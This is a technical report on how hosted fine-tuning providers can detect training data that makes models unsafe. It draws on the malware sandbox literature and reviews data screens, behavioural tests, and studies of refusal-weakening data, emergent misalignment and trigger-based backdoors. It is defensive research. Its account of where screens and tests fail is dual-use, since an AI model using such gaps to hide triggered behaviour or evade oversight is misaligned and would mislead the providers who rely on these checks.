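Changing the conditions in which malware runs can greatly increase the activity a sandbox records. In *SoK*, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on sandbox use and drew guidelines from them, such as adding documents, pictures and browsing activity to make the machine look used. They then ran 1,471 malware samples in one sandbox that followed the guidelines and one that did not. The sandbox that followed them recorded 1.6 to 11.3 times as much activity. Some samples still failed to run or lacked a component they needed, and Alrawi and colleagues concluded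 that no single setup works for every purpose.

The strongest evidence that conditions matter comes from real computers. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, analysed 7.6 million records of programs running on 5.4 million machines in 113 countries. An antivirus company had collected them in 2018, before anyone knew which of the programs were malicious. The number of actions a program performed varied across machines six times as much for malware as for harmless software, and the number of files it created varied fifteen times as much.

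Some of this variation is unintentional. The Ramnit worm creates a large number of system locks on some machines because it is trying to gain higher privileges through a flaw in certain versions of Windows 7. It doesn't need to do this if it already has administrator rights, and it can't on other versions of Windows. An analyst who tested Ramnit only on Windows 7 might write a detection rule based on the locks, and the rule would miss the worm on most other machines. Testing on a few more machines would have corrected the error. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that file names from three machines covered 90% of a sample's executions on average, and that records from more than four machines added little.

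### Why published scores were too high

Many published malware detectors have near-perfect scores. For Android malware classifiers, researchers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, and the best possible score is 1. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined such classifiers using 129,000 apps from a period of more than three years and traced the high scores to two common faults in test data.

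One fault is an unrealistic share of malware. Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate scans 10,000 files. If half are malicious, it catches 4,750 and raises 50 false alarms, so its precision is 99% and its F1 score is 0.97. If only 100 are malicious, the same detector catches 95 and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision falls to 49% and its F1 score to 0.65.

The other fault is dividing files at random, so that the classifier trains on some files newer than those in the test. It then learns about future malware, which no real product can do. The fair method is to train on older files and test on newer ones, and performance then tends to decline as malware changes. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even regularly retrained classifiers may not perform consistently.

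Kaya and colleagues found a larger gap for behaviour-based classifiers. They took three published methods that detect about 95% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate when trained and tested on sandbox records. They then applied the methods to records from real machines, using the same collection as Avllazagaj and colleagues.

| Training records | Test records | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
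| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | About 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | About 49% |

*Standard classifiers, from Kaya and colleagues.*

Much of the drop came from the choice of files. The malware in the real-machine collection had already passed the company's static checks, so it was harder to recognise than average. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox test to contain similarly difficult files, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%. The 17% is therefore not an estimate of how much malware a whole antivirus product catches.

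The rest of the drop came largely from differences between sandboxes and real machines. Evasive malware often stops early in a sandbox and leaves a very short record, so the classifiers learned to treat short records as a sign of malware. On real machines, short records weren't linked to malware. Improved training methods raised the detection rate only from 17% to 22% for classifiers trained on sandbox records, and from 49% to 52% for those trained on records from real machines.

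### Why antivirus companies use layers

Neither reading a file nor running it is good enough alone, and running every file would take many machines. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a figure of more than 680,000 new samples a day at VirusTotal. Running each one for two minutes would keep about 940 sandboxes busy around the clock. People also won't wait two minutes for an attachment to open.

Companies therefore start with the checks that need the fewest resources. As Kaya and colleagues describe it, antivirus software first compares a file with lists of known good and bad programs, then checks its reputation, searches it for signatures and applies a static classifier. These steps settle most cases. A file that remains uncertain can go to a sandbox, as Bad Rabbit did. If the user runs the file, the software monitors its behaviour on the user's machine and can still stop it.

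The early layers of detection are often enough to stop an attack. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a malware campaign that tried to attack more than a thousand customers within half an hour. Microsoft's classifiers blocked it from the first attempt.

Monitoring after release records the program under real conditions, which makes up for the sandbox's main weakness. Avllazagaj and colleagues recommend it for that reason. But by the time the monitor reacts, the malware is already running on someone's computer and may have stolen or encrypted files.

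Testing layers separately can overstate how much they catch together. Suppose static checks catch 90% of malware and a behavioural classifier catches 95% in a separate test. If their errors were independent, only 0.5% would get past both. But the behavioural classifier receives only the files that the static checks failed to catch. If it detects 60% of those, as in Kaya and colleagues' adjusted test, 4% gets through, eight times as much. To learn how well its last layer works, a company has to test it on the cases that reach it.

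### How far the comparison extends to fine-tuning

Most of the ideas in malware analysis have a counterpart in hosted fine-tuning.

| Malware analysis | Hosted fine-tuning | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Search for rows from known harmful datasets | Works for repeats, not for new material |
| Static classifier | Moderation classifier or other data screen | May learn an incidental feature instead of harm |
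| Packed code | Rows that hide what they teach | An unusual form is weak evidence of bad intent |
| Sandbox run | Behavioural test before the customer gets access | Covers only the conditions that the tester provides |
| Behaviour that depends on the machine | Behaviour that depends on a trigger | Varied tests help more than long ones |
| Monitoring on users' machines | Monitoring of the model in use | Can expose behaviour that earlier tests missed |

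Cohen's proof applies only loosely to language models. It concerns programs in general, which can run forever and can contain their own detector. A language model without outside tools accepts prompts up to a fixed length and computes each next word in a fixed number of steps, so a provider could in principle try every prompt. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten fragments, and a provider can test only a tiny sample. Exhaustive search therefore can't be relied on to find a well-hidden trigger, although the obstacle is an impossible workload rather than the logical contradiction Cohen found.

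A more important difference is that a training file does nothing until someone trains a model on it. A virus scanner and a sandbox examine the same program, which contains the harmful instructions however well its author has disguised them. A fine-tuning provider screens a dataset but runs the model trained on it, so it has to predict from the rows how they will change the model. A file like Qi and colleagues' ten harmless-looking rows contains no harmful content to find. The provider also can't quickly test a doubtful file, because it has to pay for the training first.

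A training file's effect also depends on the starting model, as it did for the school mathematics problems in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Malware depends on its surroundings too, as Ramnit does, but an analyst can look in its code for the conditions that matter. The rows of a training file don't specify which models they will damage, so a provider that changes its starting model may have to reconsider files it has already accepted.

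Unlike an antivirus company, the provider can test the exact model that the customer will use, on the servers where it will run. Much of the difference that Kaya and colleagues measured between sandboxes and real machines comes from variation in hardware, software and settings, which the provider controls. But the provider can't reproduce the customer's side of the conversation, so its test may mislead for much the same reason that a sandbox does.

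Malware researchers usually sort files into malicious ones and harmless ones, which don't damage the computer. Fine-tuning data doesn't divide as cleanly, because an honest customer's data can weaken a model's refusals. If a data screen passes a file of ordinary instructions and the tuned model then fails a behavioural test, both results may be correct. Whether the file counts as a miss depends on whether the provider is looking for bad intent or unsafe models, so a detection rate means little until the provider has decided which.

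Finally, a fine-tuning provider has more control after release than an antivirus company does. Removing ransomware doesn't restore the files it has encrypted, and copies of the program may exist on thousands of other machines. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider receives every request to it and can withdraw it at any time. Withdrawal can't take back answers the customer has already received, but it limits the harm from a mistake made before release. Providers can therefore reasonably rely more on monitoring in fine-tuning than antivirus companies can on a home computer.

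## How much can a provider catch by reading the data?

A data screen is the only check that can stop a harmful job before the provider pays for training. The simplest screens score each row for harmful content. Others run the rows through the starting model to estimate how training on them will change it, and one recent method forecasts which kinds of bad behaviour will appear after training.

A provider most needs to know what share of harmful jobs a screen catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, but few researchers have measured this. Most have instead run a removal test, in which they score every row in a dataset, delete the highest-scoring rows, train a model on the rest and check whether it is safer than a model trained on the full dataset. If it is, the scores contain some information about harm. But the test deletes a set share of the rows, often 20%, from every dataset, harmful or not,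 so it can't show which datasets a provider should have rejected.

### Moderation classifiers

Moderation classifiers are the cheapest option because they need only the text. OpenAI's public moderation tool is free up to a rate limit. It returns an overall flag for each text and a score in each of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy in each category as the area under the precision-recall curve.

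This measure starts from a ranking of the test texts from highest score to lowest. At each harmful text, precision is the share of texts up to and including it that are harmful. The area is approximately the average of those precisions. If the harmful texts are in first, third and sixth place, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. A perfect ranking scores 1. On a large test set, guessing scores about the share of texts that are harmful, whereas on AUROC it scores about 0.5.

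| Category | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.826 |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 |
| Illicit advice involving violence or weapons | 0.725 |
| Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
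| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

*Accuracy on text, from OpenAI.*

A file about fraud or malware best fits the illicit advice category, where the classifier does much worse than on sexual content. Part of that gap may come from the test data, since categories with few harmful examples tend to score lower, and OpenAI doesn't give the share of harmful examples in each category. The tests date from the classifier's release in September 2024. OpenAI also warns that the classifier may be biased when a text mentions particular demographic groups, which could affect honest customers who work with political speech or hate-speech research.

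These figures describe single texts, but a provider has to judge a whole file. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless row in a thousand. A harmless file of 1,000 rows has a 63% chance of containing at least one flagged row. If the provider rejects only files with five or more flags, the chance of wrongly rejecting that file falls to 0.4%. But the same rule would wrongly reject a harmless file of 10,000 rows 97% of the time. The cut-off therefore has to rise with file length, which allows a long file to contain more harmful rows without being rejected.

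Classifiers also score harmless-looking rows, and those scores might help identify which rows weaken refusals. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tested this with Llama Guard, Meta's moderation classifier. They ranked the rows of Alpaca and Dolly by its estimated probability that each was unsafe, trained Llama 3 on 1,000 of them, and counted how many harmful requests the tuned model answered.

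With Alpaca, fine-tuning on the 1,000 most suspicious rows produced 43.75% compliance, compared with 36.75% for random rows and 18.75% for the least suspicious, so the ranking was correct. With Dolly, the most suspicious rows produced 82.5%, but the least suspicious produced 66.75%, far more than the 37% for random rows. A provider that trusted a low score would have accepted some of the more damaging data.

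### Scores from the model's activations

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text) to predict how a training row would change the model's character. Their method uses persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction among the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Researchers find it by comparing a model's average activations on answers that show the trait with those on answers that don't.

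The score for a row is its projection difference, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write as

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training file, y′ is the answer that the starting model gives by itself, a is the activation at a chosen layer, and v is the persona vector. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let v be (0.6, 0.8):

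| | Activation for training answer | Activation for model's own answer | Projections on v | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | (2, 3) | (1, 0.5) | 3.6 and 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Row B | (3, 3) | (3, 2.5) | 4.2 and 3.8 | 0.4 |

Row B's training answer shows more of the trait, but the model already answers similarly, so training on it should change little. Training on row A would change the model more. A faster version, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter, leaves out the model's own answer and would rank row B first. In their tests, it took 57 seconds for 1,000 rows, while projection difference took 142 seconds, mostly because the model had to write its own answers.

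Kowal and colleagues tried both scores on four datasets. Half the rows in each were ordinary, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They removed the highest-scoring rows, retrained Qwen2.5-7B, and had a language model rate its answers for malice. The scores worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the bad rows resemble the trait. They were less reliable for mathematics, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that wrong mathematics answers can cause broad misalignment, even though they don't look malicious.

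Kowal and colleagues also used real data, from the Open Assistant collection of human-written conversations. Training a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) on all of it raised the malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of rows that Vector Filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. Because the full dataset did so little damage, this result is weak evidence about whether a provider could catch a harmful fine-tuning job.

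Two other methods look for weakened refusals instead of a bad character. The first is LARF, from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, and it works as follows:

1. Strengthen or weaken one layer of the starting model at a time by 10% or 20%, and count how many harmless but suspicious-sounding requests it refuses. Choose the layer that changes this count most.
2. At that layer, record the average activation for harmful requests with refusals, and for the same requests with harmful answers.
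3. Give each training row a score: its similarity to the harmful-answer average minus its similarity to the refusal average.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca rows that LARF scored highest. The tuned model complied with 39% of requests on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% for the starting model and 18.5% for a model trained on random rows. LARF made less difference on specialist data. Choosing rows with LARF instead of at random lowered Llama 3.1's compliance on another set of requests from 14.5% to 10.25% for code and from 11% to 10.25% for medical questions, but left it at 14.5% for mathematics.

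DataShield applies the projection-difference formula to a "compliance direction". To find this direction, Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and subtracted the average activation for the refusals from the average for the harmful answers. They chose the layer where the two kinds of answer were easiest to tell apart. To save time, they used the model's activation at the end of each prompt instead of having it write its own answer.

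In their removal test, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 rows each from Alpaca and Dolly, deleted the 20% with the highest scores and trained on the rest:

| Rows deleted from the training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.75% | 80.5% |
| 20%, by an earlier gradient method | 52.0% | 71.5% |
| 20%, by LARF | 39.5% | 50.25% |
| 20%, by DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% |

*Compliance of tuned Llama 3.1 with harmful requests, from Zhang and colleagues. The starting model complied with 11%.*

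DataShield removed more of the damage than the alternatives. But a provider that deleted those Dolly rows and accepted the rest would have released a model that complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Both versions of the dataset were unsafe to train on, and the removal test has no step that would have detected this.

Some details of the comparison are also doubtful. The results don't include a model trained after deleting a random 20% of the data, so part of the improvement could come from having less data. SEAL trains a separate model to rank rows, and its reported results are almost identical whether the researchers trained on the rows it ranked most dangerous or safest, which looks like a copying error. The random baselines also vary between papers. Llama 3 trained on 1,000 random Dolly rows complied with 37% of one set of harmful requests in Zhang and colleagues' experiment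 and 55.25% in Li and colleagues'.

A provider could average the row scores in each file and reject files whose average is above a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues averaged DataShield scores over seven datasets and found a strong correlation (above 0.9) with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were, which shows that the score measures compliance. To find a cut-off, someone would have to train models on many harmless and harmful files and see how much the two groups' average scores overlap.

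### Tracing behaviour back to rows

Gradient methods estimate a row's effect on the weights directly. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(z), describes how the loss on row z responds to a small change in each weight. A training step of size η on that row changes the weights by −η∇L(z). The loss on some harmful answer t then changes by approximately

−η ∇L(t) · ∇L(z)

If the dot product is positive, training on the row makes the harmful answer more likely, even if the two texts share no words. A model has billions of weights, so computing and storing a gradient for every row is difficult.

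Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced this cost by using only the last four blocks of layers and compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, in two short lists u and v. They score a row z against a harmful answer t as

score(z, t) = Σ over layers of (u_z · u_t)(v_z · v_t)

and average this over groups of similar harmful answers. With a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, they processed all 939,343 rows of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs. They compared each row with 43,469 unsafe answers, deleted the 20% of rows that matched best and trained four other models on the remainder.

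They tested each model with an automated attack that adds text to a harmful request to make the model comply. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

| Rows deleted from Tulu 3 | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| 20%, at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20%, by a language model that rated content | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
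| 20%, by an earlier gradient method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| 20%, by the new gradient method | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

*From Reddy and colleagues.*

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues also tested deleting rows at random. On the three small models, random deletion made no clear difference or slightly increased the number of successful attacks, so the improvement there came from the choice of rows. On the 8-billion-parameter model, random deletion lowered the attack success rate by two points, compared with 4.7 points when the rows were chosen. Deleting more rows didn't always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell from 38% to 30.3% as the share deleted rose to 20%, but climbed back to 39% when the share reached 40%.

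Reddy and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to a detection test. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code, and scored each against harmful answers from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on the insecure ones. The table gives the AUROC:

| Model that computed the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
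| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

Scores computed before training, the only time a data screen can run, were close to chance. The gradients showed a strong link only in a Mistral model that was already misaligned. A provider could therefore use the gradients to find the responsible rows after a tuned model fails a behavioural test, which would help an honest customer repair the file. The Tulu 3 results show that gradients from an ordinary model carry information about weakened refusals, so the problem may be specific to emergent misalignment.

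Concept Influence, the method that gives Kowal and colleagues' paper its title, combines gradients with persona vectors. An ordinary influence function asks how a training row affects the loss on one particular answer, so it tends to select rows that share words with that answer. Kowal and colleagues replaced the loss with the model's activation along a persona vector:

influence(z) = ∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

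Here f_v(x) is the activation along v for a test prompt x, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In the removal tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did better than both ordinary influence functions and the less compute-intensive projection scores. It also worked on the mathematics errors that Vector Filter sometimes missed.

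The scores also showed that some rows were much more harmful than others. Qwen had a malice score of about 1 out of 100 when trained on the whole insecure-code dataset, but roughly ten times that when trained on only the most influential rows. Calculating the scores took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 rows, about eight times as long as projection difference, not counting the time to prepare H. The calculation also needed sample answers from the tuned model, so in this form a provider can only use it to explain a harmful job after training.

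In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text in response to a trigger. They could identify the training rows responsible, without knowing the trigger, by looking for internal features that existed only after this training. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946. This ability would be valuable to a provider, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the same accuracy when the model is thousands of times larger and the submitter has tried to hide the trigger.

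### Forecasting the result of training

Before a fine-tuning job starts, a provider faces the question of whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a particular kind of bad behaviour more common. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote over 5,000 such questions for *Alignment Forecasting*, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 "failure modes", which include deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and compliance with dangerous requests.

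To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, asking each question 20 times. One option in each question was misaligned. A failure mode counts as having emerged if the model chooses the misaligned option more often than it did before training, and the increase is both statistically significant and larger than the same model's typical drift after training on harmless factual questions. Because of the second condition, the benchmark deliberately ignores small losses of safety from honest data.

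Their forecaster combines four signals:

- **Base rate (α):** how often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs.
- **Coherence (γ):** how consistently the data would teach this failure mode. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turns it into a score from 0 to 100.
- **Breadth (B):** the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode.
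- **Susceptibility (b):** how often the starting model already chooses the misaligned option.

A logistic regression, fitted to earlier runs, turns the signals into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, s is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If the dataset scores one standard deviation above average on both breadth and coherence, s rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48%. Breadth and coherence are nearly the same measurement, and dropping coherence leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the negative weight on coherence doesn't mean that coherent bad data is safer.

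Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on datasets it hadn't seen and on the five most capable models, after fitting it only to weaker ones:

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Starting model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| Frontier models that also see how weaker models turned out after the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
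| Logistic regression without the two signals from the data | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression with all four signals | 0.801 |

A strong model predicted the outcome poorly when it was only asked to read 100 rows. It did much better with the four signals, so part of the difficulty is knowing what to look for. Much of the 0.736 score for forecasting without reading the dataset comes from differences in how common the failure modes are. But a provider comparing files needs to rank datasets for the same failure mode. On that task, the base rate alone is no better than guessing, base rate and susceptibility together reach 0.700, and all four signals reach 0.792.

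This is the closest any of these methods comes to a test of whole jobs. The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a test set where a failure mode emerged in half the cases. If its two kinds of error were equally common, it would catch about 70% of harmful cases and raise false alarms on about 30% of harmless ones, which is too many for automatic rejection. Each case is also only one failure mode in one tuned model, and the 426 test cases came from 27 tuned models and nine datasets, so they contain far fewer than 426 independent jobs. When Chen and colleagues split the data in 200 other ways, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

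The forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is for any model. Susceptibility is the only signal that depends on the starting model, and it has little weight. The forecaster would therefore have trouble with data like Cao and colleagues' school mathematics data, whose effect depended on the starting model.

Chen and colleagues also tried to use the forecasts to clean a file. They gave a classifier 1,000 rows, of which 500 were harmless, 250 contained sycophantic business advice and 250 contained deliberately poor coding help. The classifier found 2% of the poor coding rows without the forecasts and 21% with them, so almost four-fifths of those rows would still remain in the file.

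Next came a removal test on 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. The forecast-based method deleted 244 rows, and Chen and colleagues compared the result with a random deletion of the same size:

| Model | Nothing deleted | 244 rows, by forecast | 244 rows, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
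| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

*Increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers after training, in percentage points, from Chen and colleagues.*

For GPT-4.1, deleting random rows worked better than deleting the suspicious ones, and Chen and colleagues have not tested an explanation for this. The differences are small because training on UltraChat had done little harm. When the team replaced 10% of the file with sycophantic advice, filtering cut the increase by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron.

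Multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation, so Chen and colleagues ran 1,500 open-ended audits of each version of GPT-4.1. They used Petri, a tool in which one model talks to the model being tested for up to 30 turns and then rates how concerning its behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 for the starting model, 2.95 after training on the full data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the full and filtered data was too small to distinguish from chance.

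### What the methods need, and which honest data they misjudge

Every method here requires someone to decide in advance what kind of harm to look for:

| Method | Access to a model | Reference material | Harm it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | None beyond the classifier | None | A fixed list of content categories |
| Persona vector | Weights of the starting model | Answers with and without a trait | The chosen trait |
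| LARF | Weights of the starting model | Harmful requests with refusals and harmful answers, plus harmless requests that sound suspicious | Weakened refusals |
| DataShield | Weights of the starting model | 100 harmful requests with refusals and harmful answers | Weakened refusals |
| Reddy and colleagues' gradient method | Weights of any suitable model, including a much smaller one | Examples of unsafe answers | Whatever those answers contain |
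| Concept Influence | Weights and sample answers of the tuned model | A persona vector | The chosen trait |
| Alignment Forecasting | Answers from the starting model | Results from earlier training runs (154 in the experiment) | One of 16 failure modes |

A company that hosts its own models has the weights, so access is mainly a problem for outside auditors. Keeping the reference material complete is harder, because a provider can't collect examples of a harm that nobody has thought of. Breadth, which measures whether a dataset would teach any of the 16 failure modes, partly addresses this. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether breadth can also predict modes left out of the forecaster's training.

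Honest data can score as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that the rows DataShield ranked as most dangerous in Dolly had longer answers and more often involved brainstorming or open questions, while classification and extracting facts from a text ranked as safe. One of the top-ranked rows was a rambling answer about what it is like to be a parent. A company training a writing assistant would look more suspicious than one training a model to sort invoices. Training on the rows ranked as dangerous did weaken refusals, so the high scores are false alarms only if the provider is looking for malice.

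Reddy and colleagues' filter also deleted a lot of ordinary technical data. Requests to "write a Python function" were 1.74 times as likely to be deleted as other rows in their subset, and mathematics rows in which a program had crashed were 1.71 times as likely. The deleted conversations included a user's "hi" with a polite greeting in reply. The researchers suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they stress that they haven't tested this. The earlier gradient method disproportionately selected lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

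The same filter deleted about 40% of the rows in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets built around harmful requests, including some rows where the answer was a refusal. A gradient screen could therefore flag a customer who adds refusals to make a model safer. OpenAI's customers report that its existing data screen already does this.

A screen can also flag fiction and other writing about bad people when the customer means no harm and the data wouldn't harm the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that make a model misaligned when researchers amplify them. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on this human-written text didn't reliably misalign the models, but training on questions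 and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A screen based only on these features would give both datasets high scores, so a publisher would have to justify training on crime novels even though they wouldn't misalign the model.

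## How much can a provider catch by running the tuned model in isolation?

A behavioural test measures a dataset's effect on a model, so a model trained on crime novels passes if it still refuses harmful requests, even if the dataset looked suspicious. But the test only measures behaviour that its prompts bring out, and the provider has to choose those prompts without knowing what the customer will ask.

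### A test with fixed harmful requests

The basic test has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.
2. Send them to the starting model and the tuned model, with the same standing instructions and sampling settings.
3. Have a judge, usually another language model, grade every answer.
4. Compare the two models, and block the tuned one if its harmful answers exceed a threshold set in advance.

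A common choice for step 1 is HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' set of 330 requests, with 30 in each category. The standing instructions in step 2 have to match because they affect refusals on their own. Before any tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worst-grade answers to between 0% and 5.5% of the requests, depending on the standing instructions.

Suppose the starting model answers 7 of the 330 requests harmfully (2.1%) and the tuned model answers 20 harmfully (6.1%). If tuning made no difference, the best estimate of the shared rate is 27 out of 660, or 4.1%. The z-score divides the gap between the two rates by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

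z = (0.0606 − 0.0212) / √(2 × 0.041 × 0.959 / 330) ≈ 2.55

An unchanged model would score this high by chance in about 0.5% of tests, so the increase is probably real. The provider can get stronger evidence from the same answers by looking only at requests where the outcome changed. If 15 requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one and 2 went the other way, z is (15 − 2) / √(15 + 2), or about 3.2.

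The provider also has to decide how large an increase in harmful compliance it will tolerate. Cao and colleagues counted refusals as weakened when harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. By that standard, 84 of their 138 tuned models would fail, although all the training data came from ordinary public datasets. A fixed ceiling on the tuned model's own rate could block customers whose data had changed nothing. Ministral-8B, one of the starting models, complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before any tuning, so it would already exceed a 20% ceiling.

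A model that refuses all 330 harmful requests in a test may still answer almost 1 in 100 similar requests. If the true rate of harmful answers is r, the chance of seeing none in 330 requests is (1 − r)³³⁰, which stays above 5% until r reaches 0.9%. For a single category of 30 requests, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 9.5%. A provider with a separate threshold for each category, as OpenAI has, would need about 300 requests per category to rule out a rate of 1%.

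Which categories a test covers matters because training on ordinary data weakens some refusals more than others. Qi and colleagues found that models trained on such data were consistently more vulnerable to requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than to those in other categories. Microsoft's test covers none of these four categories.

### Why the same model can get different scores

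A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this affects safety scores. They trained two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly and tested them with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. When they repeated the test five times on one model, the scores generally varied more after tuning than before. They varied enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on which run they used.

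A provider can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable word, but customers may use a higher one. On average, the tuned Llama models complied more often at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, so a test at zero would have made them look safer than they were in use. The Mistral models showed no clear difference.

The random seed used in training also affects how the tuned model behaves. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Cao and colleagues trained three models for each of 40 combinations of starting model and dataset, and in four combinations the three models fell on both sides of the 10-point threshold. These differences are in the models themselves, so a good test should detect them. A provider therefore has to test the exact model that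 the customer will receive, because a good result for an earlier model trained on the same file is weak evidence about the new one.

Judges also make errors. SORRY-Bench's judge agreed with human annotators at 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing the tuned model with the starting model helps because mistakes the judge makes equally often on both largely cancel out. Counting compliant answers also doesn't measure how harmful they are. Fraser and colleagues describe a hateful request that one tuned model fulfilled with an essentially harmless reply and another with a highly toxic one, and the judge counted both the same way.

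Even rates from the same set of requests may measure different things:

- Qi and colleagues counted only worst-grade answers, with one answer per request.
- *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) counts grades of 3 or higher, from a different judge, after removing the model's written reasoning.
- *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses 300 requests in 10 categories, generates answers under 49 sampling settings and counts the worst answer to each request.

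The last method generally gives a higher rate than a single attempt, because a model has to refuse all 49 times to pass. A provider can't take a threshold from one of these studies and apply it with another's judge or settings.

### Behaviour that generic prompts miss

Suppose a tuned model misbehaves only when a prompt meets some condition, and 1 prompt in 10,000 meets it. The chance that 330 random prompts include at least one such prompt is 1 − 0.9999³³⁰, or about 3%. For a 95% chance, the provider would need about 30,000 prompts.

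A provider can forecast some rare failures from a smaller set of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt produces a harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did so once. The highest probability is usually greater in a larger set of prompts, and they found that its logarithm changes predictably as the set grows.

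For instance, if the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A provider could forecast the 1.7% figure by sending far fewer than 100,000 prompts.

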